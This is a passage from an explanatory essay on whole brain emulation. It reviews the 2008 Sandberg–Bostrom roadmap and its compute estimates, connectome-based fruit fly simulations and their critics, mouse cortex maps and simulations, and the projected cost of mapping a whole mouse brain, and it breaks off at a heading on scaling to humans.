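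A preserved brain is also inactive, so anything it held only as ongoing activity, such as the contents of working memory, would be lost. The emulation would probably wake with no memory of the time just before the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the person's other memories and abilities to survive, since people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity temporarily stopped.

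### Turning the images into a model

Software would then have to align the slices, trace every cell, find the synapses and identify the types of neuron. In 2008 people did most of the tracing by hand, at a rate of one to two hours per cubic micrometre. A cubic millimetre contains a billion cubic micrometres, so tracing one would have taken a person working day and night more than 100,000 years. Sandberg and Bostrom expected automation to solve this part of the problem.

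The roadmap describes the next step, finding numbers for each component of the model, as the hardest and least understood. These numbers include the strength of a synapse, how quickly it weakens with use and what makes a neuron fire. Shape provides some clues. Synapses with a thick band of protein on the receiving side mostly excite the next neuron, while those with a thin band seem to inhibit it. In some types of neuron, shape also predicts the pattern of firing, but experiments on one well-studied type gave conflicting results.

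If the numbers were badly wrong, the network might fall silent or go into something like a seizure, and the engineers would know at once that they had failed. If they filled the gaps with averages for the species, the failure could be harder to notice, because the emulation might behave like a normal person but lack the memories or expertise of the person they scanned. Sandberg and Bostrom propose testing for this by training an animal, scanning its brain and checking whether the emulation still responds as the animal had learned to.

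### Running the model

The computer must hold the model in memory, update it fast enough and pass signals quickly between its processors. It must also simulate a body that turns nerve signals into movement and sends sensations back. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating convincing surroundings for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, a tiny fraction of what emulating the brain would take. But the emulation could not go without them for long, because people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days.

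The spinal cord has only 13.5 million neurons, so including it would make the emulation only slightly larger. Leaving it out might paralyse the simulated body for months while the emulated brain learned to work with a generic spinal cord. A model whose synapses could not change would be a more serious failure. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that such a mind would be severely confused and unable to form lasting memories. It could hardly do research, let alone help improve the next generation of emulations.

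An emulation could also be accurate but too slow to be useful. Early ones might run slower than a brain if computing power is scarce, and the distance between computers limits how fast later ones could run. The fastest axons carry a signal across the brain in about a millisecond. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so the computers running a real-time emulation can be no further apart than that. For an emulation running a thousand times faster, the limit would be 300 metres.

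### Levels of detail

The computing power needed to run an emulation depends mostly on how much biological detail it has to include. John Fiala, who attended the workshop, drew up a list of eleven levels of detail. At level 1, a model represents the mind as a set of information-processing modules, much as early AI programs did. At level 11, it includes quantum interactions between molecules. At higher levels, the modeller needs less theory about how the brain works but far more computing power.

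Sandberg and Bostrom made these estimates for a human brain running in real time:

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | Connections, their strengths and the firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ions in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
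| 7. Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also the states of groups of joined proteins | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where those groups are inside the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 10. Single molecules | Also the position and movement of each molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The roadmap describes its inputs as "quite debatable", and its arithmetic is also loose. For level 4 it assumes 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations for each and 1,000 time steps a second. The product is 10¹⁹, ten times the figure in its table. For level 5 it multiplies 10¹⁵ compartments by 1,000 operations and 10,000 time steps a second, which gives 10²². But it says the 1,000 operations are needed for a whole millisecond, not for each time step, which would reduce the total to 10²¹.

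A simulation that Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues ran on an IBM supercomputer in 2006 provides a rough check. It had 22 million neurons, each with six compartments, and 11 billion synapses. The machine had a nominal capacity of 11.5 trillion operations a second and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity. With the same number of operations per synapse, a real-time model with 10¹⁵ synapses would need about 6 × 10²¹ operations a second, which is between the two figures for level 5.

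Emulation is feasible only if everything below some level of detail can be left out or summarised. Physicists call this scale separation. They can predict the behaviour of a laser without following each atom, because the small-scale and large-scale processes are largely independent. Turbulent fluids have no such separation, because small eddies change the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is not feasible if brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect.

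In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9. The poll is weak evidence because the respondents had chosen to attend a workshop on emulation, but simplification has some experimental support. Eugene Izhikevich's model neuron reproduces 21 features of real firing patterns using 13 operations per millisecond. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the flow of ions, reproduces 19 of them using 1,200. However, this comparison covers only the cell body, not the branches and synapses, where neurons also process information.

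### What a large computer cluster could run

A cluster of 200,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI, would have a combined peak of 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, at about 10¹⁵ per chip. The roadmap estimates that a level 4 emulation needs 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the cluster could run 200 of them in real time. At level 5, the cluster would take 50 seconds to simulate each second of a single emulation's life, and at level 6 it would take nearly 14 hours.

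The peak figure leaves out memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the whole cluster has 16,000 terabytes, enough for two of the roadmap's level 4 emulations rather than 200. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ operations a second and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. By those figures, the cluster has enough computing power for 20 emulations but only enough memory for 5 to 16.

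Chips also reach their peak of 10¹⁵ only when multiplying large matrices at low precision, with the data always ready. A spiking network needs small pieces of data from many places, because each neuron may connect to thousands of others on different chips. The processors would therefore spend much of their time waiting for data. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the speed of the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

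A simulation can have as many neurons as a human brain without emulating any particular person's brain. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated one second of activity in 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, which took 50 days on 27 processors. To save memory, his program generated the connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them. An emulation of a particular person would have to keep in memory the connections scanned from that person's brain.

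### Copying a brain without understanding it

The roadmap assumes that engineers can reproduce intelligence without a theory of it. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how brain tissue is organised from knowing why it is organised that way. An emulation needs the first kind of knowledge, along with knowledge of how each part responds to its neighbours. If some rhythm of firing turns out to be essential for thought, a correct model of the neurons will produce it even if no one knows what it is for.

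Under the 2008 roadmap, engineers would still need some theory to decide which features of the tissue matter and to recognise when the model is wrong. Without a theory of the whole brain, finding an error would be difficult, because a confused emulation's behaviour would not show which of its 10¹⁵ synapses were at fault. The roadmap therefore emphasises validation. Researchers could, for example, grow an artificial network in software, take virtual slices of it and check whether their methods recover the original.

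An emulation made without a theory of how the brain produces intelligence would have the limit that Chalmers described, since greater accuracy would not make it more intelligent. Sandberg and Bostrom think engineers who had such a theory could probably use it to build AI, which would remove some of the reasons for emulating brains.

Bray (2011) argues in *Brain vs. Machine* that simple models of the brain's parts would not be enough. A synapse contains many hundreds of kinds of protein, and he finds it absurd to represent a synapse with a single line of code. Such a model would omit how molecules are constantly replaced and how synapses grow and shrink during learning. It would also leave out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, oxygen and blood flow. Bray's main objection is that a living brain needs years of development and learning to mature, and that a network would be "just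 another electric doll" without some equivalent.

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden and colleagues followed Bray's chapter with a reply by Randal Koene, who had taken part in the Oxford workshop. The roadmap already covers much of what Bray lists. If glia process information, Sandberg and Bostrom expect them to increase the memory needed at least tenfold. The increase in computing would be smaller, because calcium signals in glia take seconds or longer. The body's chemistry involves perhaps 2,500 compounds, most of which also change slowly. About 200 chemicals take part in strengthening and weakening synapses, but many may do the same few jobs, which a handful of variables per synapse could represent.

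The argument about development is weaker against emulation than against building an artificial brain from scratch. A scanned adult brain has already developed, and its structure contains the results. The emulation would still need to keep learning, so its rules for how synapses change would have to be correct.

Bray's point about proteins is harder to answer. Sandberg and Bostrom can roughly estimate the computing power needed to include a process, but that doesn't explain how the process works or whether a simpler version would be enough. If an emulation had to track protein concentrations, emulating one person would take about half a million of the clusters described above. The scanning method would also have to change, because sharper electron microscope images would not identify the proteins. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that the importance of glia, specific proteins and neuromodulators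 (chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave) was still poorly understood.

Bray's doubts were only about copying brains. He expected machines to match people at any specified intellectual task within a decade, though he thought no one had any idea how to make them conscious. He also suggested that if machines were going to take over from us anyway, modelling every detail of the brain might become a side issue.

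### What has changed since 2008

Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, mentions a group that aims to publish a revised roadmap. Zanichelli and colleagues organise their survey around recording activity in living brains, mapping brain structure and modelling brains, and they report substantial progress in all three. The roadmap's three stages did not include recording, because Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to infer how each part behaves from a scan of a preserved brain. Zanichelli and colleagues consider recordings indispensable, first to set a model's parameters and then to test it.

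In 2008 electrodes could record a few hundred neurons at a time, and they can now record several thousand. Calcium imaging, which detects the rise in calcium when a neuron fires, has gone from a few thousand neurons to about a million in the mouse cortex. Researchers now collect roughly a hundred times as much data per second as they did in 2008. No one has recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal. The best coverage is about 80 per cent of the brain in young zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300. Calcium imaging is usually too slow to separate individual spikes.

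A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In 2008 the only complete one was that of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Researchers now have several for adult fruit flies, and AI programs that trace the cells have greatly reduced the cost per neuron. In humans, the largest volume mapped in such detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. People had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons identified in it.

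**Modelling.** Models of *C. elegans* with simulated bodies reproduce some of its behaviour, and models of the whole fruit fly brain predict the activity of some circuits. Other groups have simulated simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, to show that the hardware can run networks of that size. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published models on ten criteria, including the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types and the ability to learn, and found that none scored highly on all ten.

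Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than hardware. Researchers very rarely have both a wiring map and recordings of neural activity from the same animal, and the maps usually lack the chemical detail needed to show how strong each connection is. Many different settings of a model can fit the same activity, so more recordings of the same kind would not be enough to choose between them. Researchers also need to switch particular neurons on or off and see how the rest of the network responds.

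They do not expect anyone to record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron in the foreseeable future. Their plan is to collect every kind of data from worms, fish and flies, learn how structure determines function, and then use those rules to fill in what is missing from maps of larger brains. This plan depends on the rules being similar enough across species, which nobody has shown. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

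Sandberg and Bostrom thought how suddenly human emulations appeared would depend on which obstacle was overcome last. If it was computing power, increasingly complex animal emulations would give society some warning. If it was interpreting the scans or modelling the neurons, there might be very little warning, because the computers needed to go quickly from simple animals to people would already exist. The 2025 findings are closer to the second case. If level 4 turned out to be detailed enough, a cluster like the one above could run at least two human emulations as soon as researchers knew how to build them.

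## The fruit fly brain run as software

Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that engineers could copy a brain without a theory of how it works. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is the best test of that assumption so far, because its brain is the largest that anyone has mapped completely. Since 2024, a group of neuroscientists, a start-up and many hobbyists have run maps of the fly's brain as software.

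FlyWire, a project led from Princeton University, produced the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. Researchers sliced one female fly's brain and imaged the slices with electron microscopes, much as the 2008 roadmap proposed. Software then traced the neurons, and people corrected its mistakes. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Patrick Mineault (2026) puts the corrections at 33 person-years.

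### From a wiring map to a simulation

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a simulation of 127,400 neurons with about 50 million synapses. Every neuron follows the same rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. Its voltage rises when excitatory neurons signal to it, falls when inhibitory ones do, and otherwise leaks back to a resting value. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, signals to its neighbours and starts again from rest. In symbols:

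dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting value of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds, and g is the input from other neurons. The threshold is −45 millivolts. The input loses about 63 per cent of its size every 5 milliseconds.

When a neuron fires, it changes g in each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between them. Excitatory neurons raise g, and inhibitory neurons lower it.

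Suppose an excitatory neuron has 100 synapses onto a resting neuron and fires once. The input g jumps to 27.5 millivolts, so the voltage starts rising at 27.5 ÷ 20, or about 1.4 millivolts per millisecond. The rise slows as g fades, and the voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds later at 4.3 millivolts above rest, short of the 7 millivolts needed to reach the threshold. If two such neurons fire together, their combined input would raise the voltage by 8.7 millivolts, so the receiving neuron fires.

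The synapse counts come straight from the map. The signs come from another program, which predicts from the microscope images which neurotransmitter each synapse releases. Shiu and colleagues treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output synapses were predicted to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. They did not train the model to do anything, and they took the remaining numbers from earlier studies of flies, except for the 0.275 millivolts, which they set so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove one motor neuron to about 80 per cent of its maximum.

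In the roadmap's ranking, this is a level 4 model. Simulating one second of activity took about five minutes on a single processor thread.

### Feeding and grooming

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, and MN9 fired. To check that this response depended on the fly's own wiring, they randomly shuffled the connection strengths. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real strengths but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled strengths.

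Researchers compared many of the model's predictions with living flies, mostly by optogenetics, in which chosen neurons are genetically altered so that light switches them on or off. In the largest comparison, they activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, in the model and in flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire, and 10 of those made flies extend the proboscis. Four of the 95 types that the model predicted would not make MN9 fire also made flies extend it.

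Some of the predictions were new to biologists. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though not enough to cancel the response to strong sugar. When the researchers switched the neurons on in real flies, the flies behaved the same way.

Grooming was a separate test because it uses a different circuit. Flies clean their antennae when something stimulates them. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons connect directly to a neuron that triggers the cleaning, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the simulation, only the group with 103 synapses strongly activated this neuron, though one might expect both to do so from the map alone. Calcium imaging in flies confirmed the simulated result. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the signal from the other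 group, which may explain the difference, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested this in flies.

Overall, they checked 164 predictions and found that 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. Press reports often give 95 per cent instead. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* quotes the launch text for a later project as claiming that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", and Futurism repeated the figure. It probably comes from the comparison of 106 types of neuron, where the model was right about 101, or 95 per cent.

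That comparison makes the model look better than it is, because only 14 of the 106 neuron types made flies extend the proboscis. Always predicting "no" would have been right 87 per cent of the time. The model did find 10 of the 14, all of which that approach would have missed. Without this comparison, the share of predictions that held falls to 84 per cent.

These percentages are the share of correct answers to questions about particular neurons, such as whether activating one type makes the proboscis move. They do not measure how closely a simulated fly behaves like a real one. The accuracy did not depend much on the exact strength of the synapses, and was still 85 or 88 per cent when Shiu and colleagues made every synapse 30 per cent weaker or stronger.

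Whether each connection was set to excite or inhibit mattered more. Glutamate can do either in flies, and nobody can yet predict which it does at each connection across the whole brain. When the researchers assumed that it always excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the rate of false alarms among the 106 types rose from 1 to 16 per cent. So modelling even these simple behaviours required some chemical information as well as the wiring.

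### Eon's fly with a body

The 2024 model had no body. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then feeds. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, quoted in Futurism, called the result "a copy of a biological brain" and said it was not "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology", meaning a program trained by rewarding it for good results. He said the next step, a mouse, was a question "of scale, not of kind".

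Eon Systems is interested in flies because it hopes to emulate human brains. Its *Announcement* (2026) describes human uploads that would run faster than real time, keep up with AI and retain a person's values and memories.

Two days later the company's engineers gave a more cautious account in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes information from the simulated body to the simulated brain and sends commands back. The parts came from several places:

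| Part of the simulated fly | Origin |
|---|---|
| Brain activity after taste or touch | The Shiu model, built from the FlyWire connectome |
| Vision | An existing model of 64 types of visual neuron, based on their wiring and on the task they perform |
| Commands to turn, walk, groom or feed | The firing of a few neurons in the Shiu model, converted by rules that the engineers chose by hand |
| Leg movements in walking | Existing controllers trained to imitate real flies, with slight changes |
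| The body | NeuroMechFly, an existing physical model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly |

Vision had so little effect on behaviour that Eon's engineers called it somewhat "decorative". To send commands to the body, Eon used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body and often work in groups. Its engineers compare this to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without modelling the engine. The comparison is fair, but the fly's equivalent of an engine is mostly more neurons, in the nerve cord. FlyWire did not map these, so Eon replaced the nerve cord with trained software.

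Wissner-Gross's description therefore fits only part of the simulation. Activity in a simulated connectome helped determine what the fly did next, but controllers trained by imitation produced its leg movements.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, showed that realistic walking can be misleading. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that her team connected a simulated fly body to the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has no legs. They used deep reinforcement learning to train a network that converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, said that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in Eon's way might make it walk too, and that Eon had not published enough detail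 to show whether its model was more accurate than a random one. Shiu partly agreed, saying that Eon's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The criticism is stronger for walking than for feeding. Eon used MN9 firing to trigger feeding, and the 2024 shuffling test had already shown that a random set of connection strengths almost never makes MN9 respond to sugar. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory recommends running the same kind of test on embodied models, by replacing the connectome with a random one and checking whether the behaviour persists.

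### The male fly and the video games

A newer map includes the missing ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) announced it in October 2025, and *Cell* published the full study in September 2026 as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* by Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026). Janelia led the project, and Google Research and the University of Cambridge took part, though many headlines credited Google. The map has about 166,700 neurons and, according to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), about 125 million connections and 11,691 types of neuron.

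AI now helps with the damaged block edges that worried Sandberg and Bostrom. Michał Januszewski of Google Research says in IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that his team uses a generative model to fill in the gaps where blocks meet. Another AI program then follows each neuron across the joins.

The map lets researchers follow signals from the senses to the neurons that drive the muscles; FlyWire's brain map did not allow this for most behaviours. In a companion study, a team at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon traced taste receptors from many parts of the body into the brain and on to the circuits for swallowing and walking. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* quotes one of the researchers, Inês de Haan Vicente, describing the result as a "hypothesis-generation tool". It shows which neurons to manipulate next, but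 researchers still have to do the experiments.

Within days of the *Cell* publication, programmers had connected simulations of the map to video games. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Oklahoma, chose the shooting game *Doom*. His program converts the brightness and colour of each frame into signals for 4,146 light-sensing neurons, then converts the activity that follows into steps, turns and shots. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a punishment. Infobae reported that the character still could not survive after thousands of rounds. Wormuth told the *New York Times*, in a report that Business Standard reprinted as *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), that the fly had killed an enemy but probably had not learned that it needed to. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* adds that an earlier version had failed basic tests of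 conditioning.

Another programmer, Jessica Paquette, used the map to control the hero of *Super Mario 64*, who jumped and ran into a wall. Others reported more success. Mark Unthank, a developer in Italy, got a simulated fly to park a car after hundreds of failed attempts.

A simulation closes the loop if what the animal senses changes its neural activity, the activity moves its body, and the movement changes what it senses next. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most do not close the loop. A fly that seemed to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber* was trained too heavily on a single song. It made little use of what it saw and could not play other songs.

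In other projects, the programmer trains a flexible program on top of the connectome. That program may learn the game from almost any activity that reaches it, much as Brunton's network learned to walk from a worm's signals. Some programmers instead train the connectome itself by backpropagation, which adjusts the connection strengths step by step to reduce errors, so the strengths no longer come from the fly. In both cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point". He considers a full loop through an unaltered connectome an unsolved research problem, though he expects the nerve cord in the new map to help.

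Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle to simulating a brain of this size. PlayGround.ru reports that a computer with eight processor cores can run one simulated fly in *Minecraft* in real time. A faster computer would speed up the simulation but would not make it resemble a real fly more closely.

### What a wiring map leaves out

The connection strengths in the Shiu model never change, so the simulated fly cannot learn. It also has no hunger, arousal or mating state, all of which alter how a real fly reacts to the same taste. Wormuth tried to include learning in the *Doom* program by letting the dopamine signal change some of the connections, but the simulated fly has not become better at the game.

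Shiu and colleagues traced one of their model's wrong predictions to a chemical missing from the model. Neurons of a type they call Usnea are important for feeding in living flies, but the model predicted that activating or silencing them would make no difference. The researchers suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can spread beyond a synapse and act on distant cells. Synapse counts don't show whether a neuron uses them. When the researchers reduced the activity of a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as they do when Usnea is silenced.

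Another error came from assuming that every neuron is silent until something excites it. Neurons called Phantom seem to promote feeding by inhibiting cells that normally suppress it. In the model those cells are already silent, so inhibiting them does nothing. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to do badly on any circuit that relies on constant background inhibition.

Real neurons also vary in their thresholds, shapes and the ion channels that govern their voltage, but the model gives them all the same values. It also leaves out gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells, because the microscope images do not show them.

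One way to fill such gaps is to infer the missing numbers from what a circuit does. The visual model in Eon's fly uses this method. According to Eon Systems, the model's developers combined the wiring with a visual task and could then predict activity across the brain's motion-detecting region. The result is encouraging for emulation, but the method requires knowing what the circuit is for. Nobody knows this in enough detail for most of a brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped that engineers would not need to know it.

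Recordings from the whole brain would show how well a model performs outside the circuits its makers chose to test. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons in the Shiu model, or about 0.4 per cent, while a living brain always has more of its neurons active. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, and rely only on broad differences between conditions.

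Shiu and colleagues also experimented on living flies, not the one whose brain FlyWire mapped, so their results concern what flies have in common. An upload would have to reproduce what one individual had learned, which they did not test. The trained-animal test that Sandberg and Bostrom proposed would check for this.

### The worm

*C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers began mapping its connectome more than fifty years ago. Gerry Rubin, a senior author of the male fly study, was a student at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge in 1971. He remembers that his colleagues had bought a large computer to trace the worm's neurons, IBTimes Australia reports. After about two years they realised that the computer was far too weak, so they traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints with coloured markers.

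The worm's complete wiring has been available for decades, but nobody has fully emulated the worm. Most of its neurons do not fire spikes, so the simple rule in the fly model would describe them poorly. Shiu and colleagues cite experiments in which the wiring poorly predicted how activity spreads through a living worm, apparently because many signals travel outside the synapses. They conclude from this, and from work on a small circuit in crustaceans, that wiring limits how a circuit can work but does not fully determine it.

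The fly model may have done better because its test was easier. Shiu and colleagues studied two reflexes whose inputs and outputs were already well known, and mostly asked which neurons took part. The worm experiments examined how a signal spreads through a whole nervous system, which is closer to what an emulation must reproduce. Wiring and predicted neurotransmitters were enough to identify most of the important neurons in the fly's reflexes, but the worm evidence makes it doubtful that they would be enough for an entire brain.

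Flies may also be a favourable case. Their wiring is largely the same from one animal to the next, apart from developmental errors that affect about 0.5 per cent of neurons, according to MRC LMB's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped*. Mineault adds that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does, whereas more of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning.

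## The mouse brain and the cost of reaching a human one

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fruit fly's. Nobody has completely mapped a mouse brain, but researchers have mapped a small piece of one in great detail. They have also simulated a whole mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer, from much less specific data.

### One cubic millimetre of one mouse

In 1979 Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the way all its neurons fire as an example of an impossible request in neuroscience. The MICrONS Consortium (2025) came fairly close to meeting it in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*.

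Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine first recorded the activity of an estimated 75,909 neurons in the mouse's brain. The neurons carried an added gene for a protein that glows when a cell is active. Over several days, a microscope recorded the glow while the mouse watched film clips and other videos from a treadmill, with its head held still. The Allen Institute in Seattle then cut the same piece of brain into almost 28,000 slices. Five electron microscopes took six months to image them and produced 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of data. Researchers at Princeton used software to trace the cells and found 524 million synapses.

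Much of the resulting map is still uncorrected. By September 2024 it had received more than a million corrections, but only 1,433 of its 84,035 separately traced neurons had proofread axons. An axon needs between 100 and 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week, so one axon can take from a day to two weeks. Software does much better with dendrites, the thicker branches that receive signals, and assigned 99 per cent of their inputs to the right neuron.

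The recordings also have gaps because the microscope covered the neurons over 14 sessions, a few layers at a time, and never captured them all at once. Experts have matched 15,439 neurons in the electron microscope images to their recorded activity, and software has matched about twice as many, but less accurately.

Even so, emulation researchers most need wiring and activity data from the same animal, because they can then check whether one predicts the other. In this mouse it partly did, as neurons that responded to similar images were more likely to connect to each other. This held across layers and visual areas.

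### A whole cortex from general data

In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications announced a simulation of a mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. It has almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the Allen Institute's news release (Dueweke, 2025). Anton Arkhipov, who led the institute's work, told GeekWire that each neuron is modeled as a tree of hundreds of compartments, which corresponds to level 5 of the 2008 roadmap. Fugaku needed up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

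The simulation does not copy any particular mouse, though the release calls it a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex". Its builders took the properties of neurons from one Allen Institute database and the connections between regions from another, and both databases combine measurements from many animals. Since nobody has mapped 26 billion real synapses in one mouse, the builders filled in the individual connections from general patterns. The same model would therefore represent two mice that had learned to run different mazes. An emulation of either mouse would need the connections formed by that mouse's own learning.

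The simulated cortex cannot learn, because its connections don't change. Arkhipov said it also leaves out neuromodulators and lacks detailed sensory input. He added that a simulation can run well and still be incomplete or wrong about the biology. But he thinks Fugaku could hold an equally detailed model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons.

Simplified simulations have already reached the size of a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They derived the wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot distinguish individual neurons. To save memory, their program, like Izhikevich's in 2005, regenerates synapses by a fixed rule whenever it needs them. An emulation of a particular person could not use this method.

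### What a complete mouse map would cost

The New York Times (2025) reports that a mouse brain has a volume of 500 cubic millimetres and that mapping all of it with current methods would take decades or centuries. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 survey of brain emulation, summarises a detailed 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). By that estimate, imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years.

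The imaging part of this estimate already assumed much faster microscopes. MICrONS used five microscopes for half a year, or 2.5 microscope-years, to image slightly less than one cubic millimetre. Wellcome's plan allows 100 microscope-years for 500 cubic millimetres, which requires each microscope to work more than ten times as fast.

Proofreading is the larger problem. Wellcome's *scaling connectomics* estimates that proofreading a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years with today's technology, compared with 33 for the fly brain. That may be too low. At 2,000 hours per person-year, it allows less than three hours per neuron, but Schons writes that a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, the total would be 1.4 million person-years. Schons also puts the current cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would cost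 $70 billion.

Schons remembers thinking brain emulation was absurd when he saw the 2023 projection. Because of three new techniques, he now thinks a full map of a mouse brain could take about five years and cost $100 million.

The oldest of them is expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015. Light microscopes cannot separate details closer together than about 200 nanometres, which is too coarse for thin axons and synapses. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies and make it swell. If it becomes 20 times as long in every direction, details that were 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart, and a light microscope can distinguish them. The volume grows 8,000-fold, so a mouse brain would fill about four litres. Researchers can also stain the swollen tissue for particular proteins, similar to how Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to find "silent"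 synapses.

Protein barcodes are meant to make proofreading easier. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation developing them, estimates that proofreading accounts for more than 95 per cent of the cost of a mouse map made with electron microscopes. In its method, each neuron produces its own combination of added proteins, and coloured antibodies make the combination visible. If the software loses an axon at a damaged spot, it can look for a piece with the same combination on the other side. Ten proteins that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give about a million. A mouse has more neurons than that, but the software mainly has to distinguish neurons that run close together.

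The third technique is better tracing software. Google Research trained a program, PATHFINDER, on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so that it learned how real neurons branch and curve. When the software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores how plausible the resulting neuron looks and rejects the unlikely ones. Schons reports that it proofreads 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour and reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. In 2008 a person needed one to two hours to trace a cubic micrometre.

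Of the three, only automated tracing has been used to make large maps. MICrONS and the fly projects both relied on earlier tracing software, and people corrected the results. Schons cites no whole brain mapped by expansion or with barcodes, and describes barcoded mouse maps as something E11 Bio hopes to make feasible.

His $100 million also seems low. An 80-fold reduction in Wellcome's proofreading costs would still leave $88–263 million to pay, before any imaging. To reach $100 million, the barcodes would have to remove most of that remaining cost, and light microscopes would have to be much cheaper than electron microscopes. Later in the same essay, Schons puts the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and further ones in the tens of millions. The US National Institutes of Health began a more modest programme in 2023, which aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse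 brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

### From a mouse to a human

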